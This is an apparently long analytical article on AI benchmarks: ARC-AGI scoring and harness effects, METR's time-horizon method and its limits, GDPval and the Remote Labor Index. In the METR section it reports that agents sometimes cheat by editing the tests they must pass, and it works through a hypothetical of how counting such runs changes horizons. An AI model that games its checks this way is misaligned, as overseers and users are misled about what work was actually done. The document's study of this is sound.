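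The puzzle requires only a grasp of shapes and of inside and outside, not vocabulary or school mathematics. Chollet's test assumes a small stock of such "core knowledge", which people acquire very early, so that differences in schooling or reading don't decide the result. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising the answers to old ones shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in a puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper for the benchmark's third version, reports that people take about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

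ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo and a click. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

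ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses one of the games, tu93, to illustrate how Astra plays. The game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player doesn't know that, or which patch of colour it controls. It has to press a key, compare the pictures before and after, and infer what moved and what blocked the way. Then it has to guess what counts as winning. In a version of the test that let it write and run code, Astra first built a small program for finding routes. It added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols move, which a player needs because a route planned around the walls alone can lead into a patrol. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against the screen.

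The foundation's designers also tried to prevent programs from beating a game through luck or experience with another game. A program that presses keys at random for a million moves must not beat any level after the tutorial. The designers consider two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by the number of actions it takes. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it, *h*, and compares it with the agent's number, *a*:

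level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent

An agent that completes a level in 100 actions when people need 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. An agent scores nothing for a level it doesn't complete, and restarting a level counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026).

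Later levels count for more in a game's overall score (*Schema*, 2026). The example below assumes that each level's weight equals its level number.

| Level | People's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 11% | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 256 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 115% | 5 | 575 |
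| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1,192 and the weights to 21, so the agent scores about 57 per cent for the game, although it completed five of the six levels. On level 5 it needed fewer actions than people and would have scored 156 per cent without the maximum. An agent that completed all six levels with a third more actions than people would also score about 56 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the score whether an agent failed to understand part of the game or understood all of it slowly.

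The squaring also makes progress look more sudden than it is. If an agent completes every level, halving its actions from four times the human number to twice raises its score from 6 to 25 per cent, but halving them again raises it to 100.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count toward the score, however long the model reasons between them. This fits Chollet's definition, which concerns experience rather than computing power, but it leaves out the cost. Astra's run at its highest reasoning setting cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

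Paying people this way may also make the AI systems look slightly better by comparison, because it rewards people for finishing a game but not for using few moves. On the other hand, the baseline excludes everyone who gave up on a level, so it reflects the more successful players. The testers were about 500 members of the public, and the foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles.

### How fast the scores rose

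The program that won the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, however much text their developers trained them on. They improved when developers got them to reason at length before answering. Late in 2024, OpenAI's o3 did so well that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) told readers to update their intuitions about AI. But o3 scored only 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores.

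Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on 9 July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July and completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra reached 62.7 per cent at the beginning of September. The best score rose by about 7 points in the first three and a half months and by 55 in the next eight weeks.

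The scoring rule explains some of this jump, but probably not most of it. Less than six months earlier, ARC Prize had predicted that models would need far more exploration than people even once they could solve the games. Instead, it found that a frontier model usually takes about as many actions as a person once it "understands" a game's mechanics. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many.

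The results are harder to interpret as a measure of learning, because Chollet's definition divides by experience, and people outside the company that made an agent can't see the experience that matters most, which is how many similar games it met in training. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to worry about this with the older puzzles, whose files represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor this code, yet the model's reasoning translated the numbers into the right colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can go further and have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or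 on purpose.

The 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2 also supports the suspicion. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a model, very small by current standards at 76 million parameters, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.7 per cent on the public leaderboard. This is more than ten times o3's score a year earlier, though not on exactly the same puzzles. The small model is clearly not more generally intelligent than o3, which could write essays and programs. A system can apparently score about a third on ARC-AGI-2 with a narrow skill, which Chollet designed the series to rule out.

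No comparable evidence exists for Astra and ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3's games are harder to imitate in bulk than static puzzles, and the foundation keeps most of them private. But testing a commercial model means sending it the games over the internet, so each run further exposes the 55 "semi-private" games. Scores from the first months are therefore better evidence of learning than the near-perfect scores that came later.

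### One model, two scores

Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent came from the same games on the same day. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning but lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The harness behind the higher score, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for managing long tasks. It keeps Astra's reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long session into a summary, a process known as compaction.

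The argument about which setup is right had started before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, compared the two setups for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with retained reasoning and compaction. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it tests every model without its provider's special settings to keep the comparison fair.

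Both sides have a point, because the two setups test different things. The standard harness comes closer to testing the model by itself, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI's setup tests the whole system that a customer can buy.

The details suggest that much of what the standard harness tests is note-taking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. In the standard harness, it did better with no reasoning effort (35.2 per cent) than with low effort (17.5 per cent). That would make little sense if the score depended only on how well Astra can reason. It makes more sense if the score depends on whether the model writes down the right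 things before it forgets them.

Later models show the same gap. For the models after GPT-6 Astra, the standard scores below come from Faisal, and the higher scores come from Faisal and ARC Prize.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

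The harness even affects which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on best scores, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points under standard conditions. Different models' scores are therefore not comparable unless they come from the same harness. At Astra's launch, many outlets, including The Next Web by its own admission, made this mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7 per cent, still an eightfold improvement in under two months.

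Outside the laboratories, Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says its harness enabled Claude Opus 5 to solve every level by letting the model search a log of the game and write scripts to analyse it. The foundation had measured the same model at 30.2 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and outsiders can normally run only the 25 public games, so it deserves less weight than the foundation's results. But if it is roughly right, some of the ability that Astra seemed to add in September was already there in July, and better software could bring it out. A low score in a plain harness is a poor guide to how a model will perform after people have spent a few months building tools for it.

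ARC-AGI-3 can still be useful for comparing models. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 94.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0, 57.5 and 0.4 per cent. These models may have trained heavily on the older kind of puzzle, or exploring an unfamiliar game may require abilities that solving a puzzle doesn't. Harnesses may also explain part of the difference, since the results list doesn't show which one produced each score. Whatever the reason, doing well on the first two tests evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on the third.

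### When a passed test gives way to a harder one

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter, Astra was more efficient than the typical tester at games it was presumably seeing for the first time. The foundation still declines to call it AGI because of the limits of the games, which have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and most of which people finish within a few minutes. In ordinary life, goals are vague, other people change their minds, and it may take months to discover that a plan was bad. The definition also covers much that no game on a coloured grid could test, including whether a system keeps what it has learned after the game ends.

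The obvious complaint is that the foundation will always say there is a gap between AI and human-level AGI. It produced ARC-AGI-2 after models passed ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 was ready by the time they passed ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this gap as "definitionally a moving target". If no result could lead the foundation to say that the gap has closed, we can learn nothing about Astra from its verdict.

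The best reply is that the definition has stayed the same even though the tests have changed. If ordinary people can do something and a system can't, the system lacks a human ability. If it then learns to do that thing, it may still lack others. The foundation's record also suggests that it doesn't invent a new test whenever a model passes the old one. It had already announced ARC-AGI-2 when it published o3's result in 2024. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it had been developing ARC-AGI-3 for six months by January 2026, when the best entry in its competition on ARC-AGI-2 had reached only 24 per cent. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

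This reply works only if some result would count as success, and the foundation's own design rule suggests one. Its tests are meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so if designers try hard to build another such test and fail, the gap that the series measures has closed. How long each test has lasted gives some idea of how close designers are to that point. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 lasted sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months in its easier harness. The trend may exaggerate the underlying progress, because developers now put far more money and attention into these tests than they did in 2019. Still, one would not expect each test to last less time than the one before if new tests were exposing ever deeper weaknesses.

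The reply will be harder to defend for ARC-AGI-4. Faisal says its designers are aiming at an "invention gap", with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. A machine's failure on the earlier versions was informative because members of the public had solved their puzzles and games, but few people have ever had an idea that was new to the world. If ordinary testers can do the new tasks, then a model that fails them lacks something most people have. If they can't, the foundation will have moved the threshold from ordinary people to inventors, and the complaint will be justified.

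## How long a task AI can complete, and how reliably

Most people finish an ARC-AGI-3 game within minutes, but much paid work takes hours or weeks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

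A model's time horizon is the amount of serial human labour it can replace half the time, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations. This is easy to mistake for how long the model can work unattended, but models usually finish much faster than people do. The labour has to be serial because otherwise any pile of small jobs would count as a long task. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

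### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR begins with a set of tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

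Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, then do the tasks while being timed. They generally get the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

Next, the model attempts every task several times in a harness that gives it tools. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded result, such as how much faster a program runs, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

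The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in human time. Fitting finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as ten hours to twenty.

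All this assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines, which is generally true. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' average success rates from task to task. Models have more chances to make mistakes in longer tasks, and newer models recover from mistakes better. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

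### Half the time, most of the time and nearly always

On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to recover the slope. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes, so

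β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With this slope, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. A success rate of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1, and the curve reaches these at

*t* = 289 × e^(−ln 99 / 0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes

which is about seven seconds.

| Success rate | Length of task on Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|
| 25% | About 32 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
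| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The seven-second estimate for Opus 4.5 is too uncertain to treat as the limit of its reliable work, because it depends heavily on the slope, which in turn depends on the 80 per cent figure. The 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, but eleven times shorter for Opus 4.5. If it had been five times shorter, at 58 minutes, the same calculation would have put the 99 per cent horizon at 84 seconds.

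The 80 per cent figure also falls in a range where it is hard to measure precisely. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's success rate should therefore hardly change over that range either, so a few extra successes or failures could move the point at which it crosses 80 per cent by many minutes.

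METR cannot easily measure the 99 per cent horizon directly. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short and almost all of them free of faults. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers to one task in fifty, even a perfect model would score only 98 per cent.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks are in the first group can rely on GPT-5 for much longer work than its curve suggests, while there is no point in retrying tasks in the second group.

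Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that we have no data at 95 or 99 per cent. He is right that the bar is low for work that nobody checks. If a job requires ten independent tasks to succeed, and each has an 80 per cent chance, the whole job succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per task, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. But when results are easy to check, as with a program that can be tested, a model that succeeds half the time can save a lot of work.

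Requiring higher reliability seems to delay progress rather than stop it. In Kwa and colleagues' data, horizons doubled every 204 days at 80 per cent reliability and every 207 days at 50 per cent. At that rate, a horizon five times shorter is about 16 months behind. Nobody knows whether the same holds at 99 per cent, but METR expects it does because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are so similar.

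### From minutes to at least 16 hours

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and measured many of the models again. The table uses METR (2026) for models up to Opus 4.5 and Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, for Opus 4.6. METR added Mythos Preview in May and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
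|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
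| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 h | Beyond the reliable range |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The January figures for the later models are therefore probably somewhat too high.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The January update put it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day estimate is the least certain because it rests on the fewest models. The March correction should lengthen it a little, since lowering the latest horizons makes the trend less steep.

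Fithian's result suggests another reason to doubt the faster rates. If tasks of 3 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, a model that can do the first needs only a small improvement to do the second. GPT-4 was at the bottom of this range in 2023, so part of the rapid growth since then came from crossing it. But growth did not slow once models passed 30 minutes. Lee puts o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 14 months later, reached 12 hours. That is just over four doublings, or about one every 100 days. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone would allow anything from two to five months per doubling.

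The doubling time is still more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of uncertain human completion times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10 per cent, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error doubles the estimated length of every task, it doubles every horizon but doesn't change the rate of growth. Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the trend. The new suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because GPT-4's estimated horizon fell and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent.

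### Where the task suite runs out

To find a model's 50 per cent point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually doesn't. For the best models, too few of the second kind remain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. According to Lee, METR's David Rein stressed that the organisation is serious when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

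Having few tasks also makes the measure easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which AI companies train their models on for commercial reasons. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon unintentionally, and the gain might not extend to other kinds of work.

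An agent may also cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by editing the test it has to pass. METR uses software to search for suspicious runs and has several people review them before it settles the scores, but it still has to decide how to count runs with cheating. In June 2026, it gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted those runs, and did not regard any of them as robust.

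A made-up example shows how far apart such values can be. Suppose a model attempts a set of 16-hour tasks, completes 40 per cent honestly, cheats on 30 per cent and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if we exclude the runs where it cheated, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. On a curve with Opus 4.5's slope, these rates imply horizons of about 8, 26 and 68 hours. Counting cheating as failure seems right for predicting what work the model will deliver, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly.

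The human completion times used to calculate these horizons also have weaknesses. Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded, and METR ignores the rest when it calculates how long a task takes. Leaving out a failed six-hour attempt makes a task look shorter, because the attempt is evidence that the task is long. ErnestScribbler estimates that including the failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people, and too unrepresentative a group, to support the conclusions that others draw from the graph. That is a good reason not to read the horizons to the nearest hour, but it casts less doubt on the trend, because every model is compared with the same human times.

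More importantly, the people METR timed were new to the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to complete some tasks from METR's own software projects. The AI did about as well as one would predict from the contractors' times, but worse than one would predict from the maintainers' times. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR's horizons therefore compare AI with a capable new hire or freelancer, not with an employee who knows the project.

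### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria. Most jobs involve other people and shifting goals, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether a resource is limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They improved at a similar pace on both, though even the messiest tasks could be scored automatically. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone.

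Two AI companies have published success rates for agents on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them.

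We can fit METR's curve to these figures by treating the middle of each range as the typical task length. The 50 per cent horizon was then about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon barely changed, rising from about 13 minutes to 16 or 17. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially for estimating the 80 per cent horizon, because 80 per cent is far above any success rate used in the fit.

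Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the chart badly misleads people about what AI can do at work.

Naam's comparison is a strong warning against treating METR's hours as hours of an employee's work. But much of the gap may come from measuring different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, two hours of their time might correspond to 10 to 36 hours for the newcomers on METR's scale, which fits METR's estimate for Mythos Preview quite well. At an 80 per cent success rate, the same adjustment still leaves a two- to eightfold gap, which probably reflects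 messier work, though Naam's METR-style figures are themselves extrapolations. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that no model met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

### Other kinds of work

Almost everything in METR's suite is software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its graphical interface, although the data were often less reliable. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the longest were 16 hours, a horizon three orders of magnitude shorter would be about a minute. A time horizon is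 therefore incomplete without the kind of task it applies to.

For open-ended work, where a result can always be a bit better, METR has tried measuring money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value than the person only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training 1 per cent faster. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5 per cent. The estimate of what people cost is very uncertain, and the contestants had already made the program more than 20 times faster, so the easy gains were gone.

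METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result would mean less if the researchers would also have rejected many proposals from capable people.

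One would expect these weaknesses from how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a computer can instantly reward a correct program or proof, but nobody can do that for a research plan whose merits will take a year to emerge. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists hard-to-check work among the main remaining limitations and suggests looking for AI wins in competitions that no computer can mark, such as essay prizes. Hard-to-check work is also harder to measure. METR could build a long series of measurements for software because a program scores every run, but a comparable series for judgement would need skilled people to assess each attempt and agree on which ones succeeded.

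## How much paid work AI can do

METR's software tasks cover only a small part of the "economically valuable work" that OpenAI's charter uses to define AGI. Two other benchmarks cover more of it. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on single tasks from many occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests them on whole freelance projects.

### Single tasks from 44 occupations

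In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 per cent of US GDP. In each sector they picked the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60 per cent of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a spreadsheet quote for a customer, using a price list and looking up the relevant standards online. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

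To score a model, an expert in the occupation reads the request, then ranks unlabelled work from the model and a professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The grading isn't perfectly blind, because graders may recognise a model's style. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers the model's work or calls a tie. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6 per cent. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026.

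When ties count as successes, the human level is above 50 per cent. The standard GPT-5.2 won 50 per cent of its comparisons, tied 21 per cent and lost 29 per cent, so it scored 71 per cent. Two equally good experts with the same share of ties would each win 39.5 per cent and score 60.5 per cent, which puts GPT-5.2 above the human level. Claude Opus 4.1 lost more than half of its comparisons, so it was still below that level.

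The charter says "outperform", so ties shouldn't count towards its threshold. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of its comparisons outright. That model would arguably have met the charter's definition in early 2026 if GDPval were a fair sample of all paid work, but GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. Its instructions also contain all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less. A win rate also doesn't show how serious the losses are, since a badly formatted spreadsheet and an invented price each count as one loss.

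A model can still be worth using when it is well below the human level. Suppose a professional spends an hour checking the model's attempt at a seven-hour task, and does the task herself if the attempt isn't good enough. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, her expected time is

1 + 7(1 − *p*) hours

At a 71 per cent success rate, this comes to about three hours, and she breaks even at 14 per cent, or one success in seven. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed several such arrangements and found potential savings in time and money. The calculation assumes that she notices every bad result, which is a strong assumption when the work looks polished.

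### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recording of the voice-over. The projects took people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

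Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether the AI's work is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. At launch in October 2025, Manus had the highest rate, 2.5 per cent, and GPT-5 had 1.7 per cent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

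The automation rate counts every project equally, however much the client paid. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent. That is half its automation rate, because the few projects it completed were cheaper than average.

In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 raised the best automation rate to 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that rate, along with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Early news coverage, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, put Fable 5 at 16.1 per cent.

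Some of this improvement came from better harnesses. In the first evaluations, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent is real progress in what people can buy, but we can't attribute all of it to the models.

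The evaluators agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time at launch, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable, because nearly all of the work was unacceptable. Two judges who each accepted a random 3 per cent of projects, without looking at them, would also agree 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did audit every deliverable marked as a success. They expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

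Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge makes the grading less reliable. The Center for AI Safety built a judge and tuned it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts on average. But it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which is the kind of work current agents are bad at.

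### Why one model scored 71 per cent and 2.5 per cent

GPT-5.2 took both tests, so the difference between its scores can't come from comparing a new model with an old one.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One task | One complete project |
| Source | Experts wrote the tasks for the test | Mostly past work by freelancers |
| Usual output | Text, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, designs, audio |
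| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | A grader prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | Evaluators find it acceptable and at least as good |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |

One possible explanation is that a project is a bundle of tasks and a single bad part spoils the whole. If a project had eleven parts, and GPT-5.2 did each of them acceptably 71 per cent of the time, it would complete

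0.71¹¹ ≈ 0.023

or about 2 per cent of projects. That is very close to its actual score. But on this account long projects should fail much more often than short ones, and the Center for AI Safety found that they don't. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index were flat or rose slightly with the time the work took a person. Brand and Burnham also review a benchmark called APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours. The best score there in February was 30 per cent, far below the best on GDPval's longer tasks, though the designers of APEX-Agents deliberately made its tasks hard for models.

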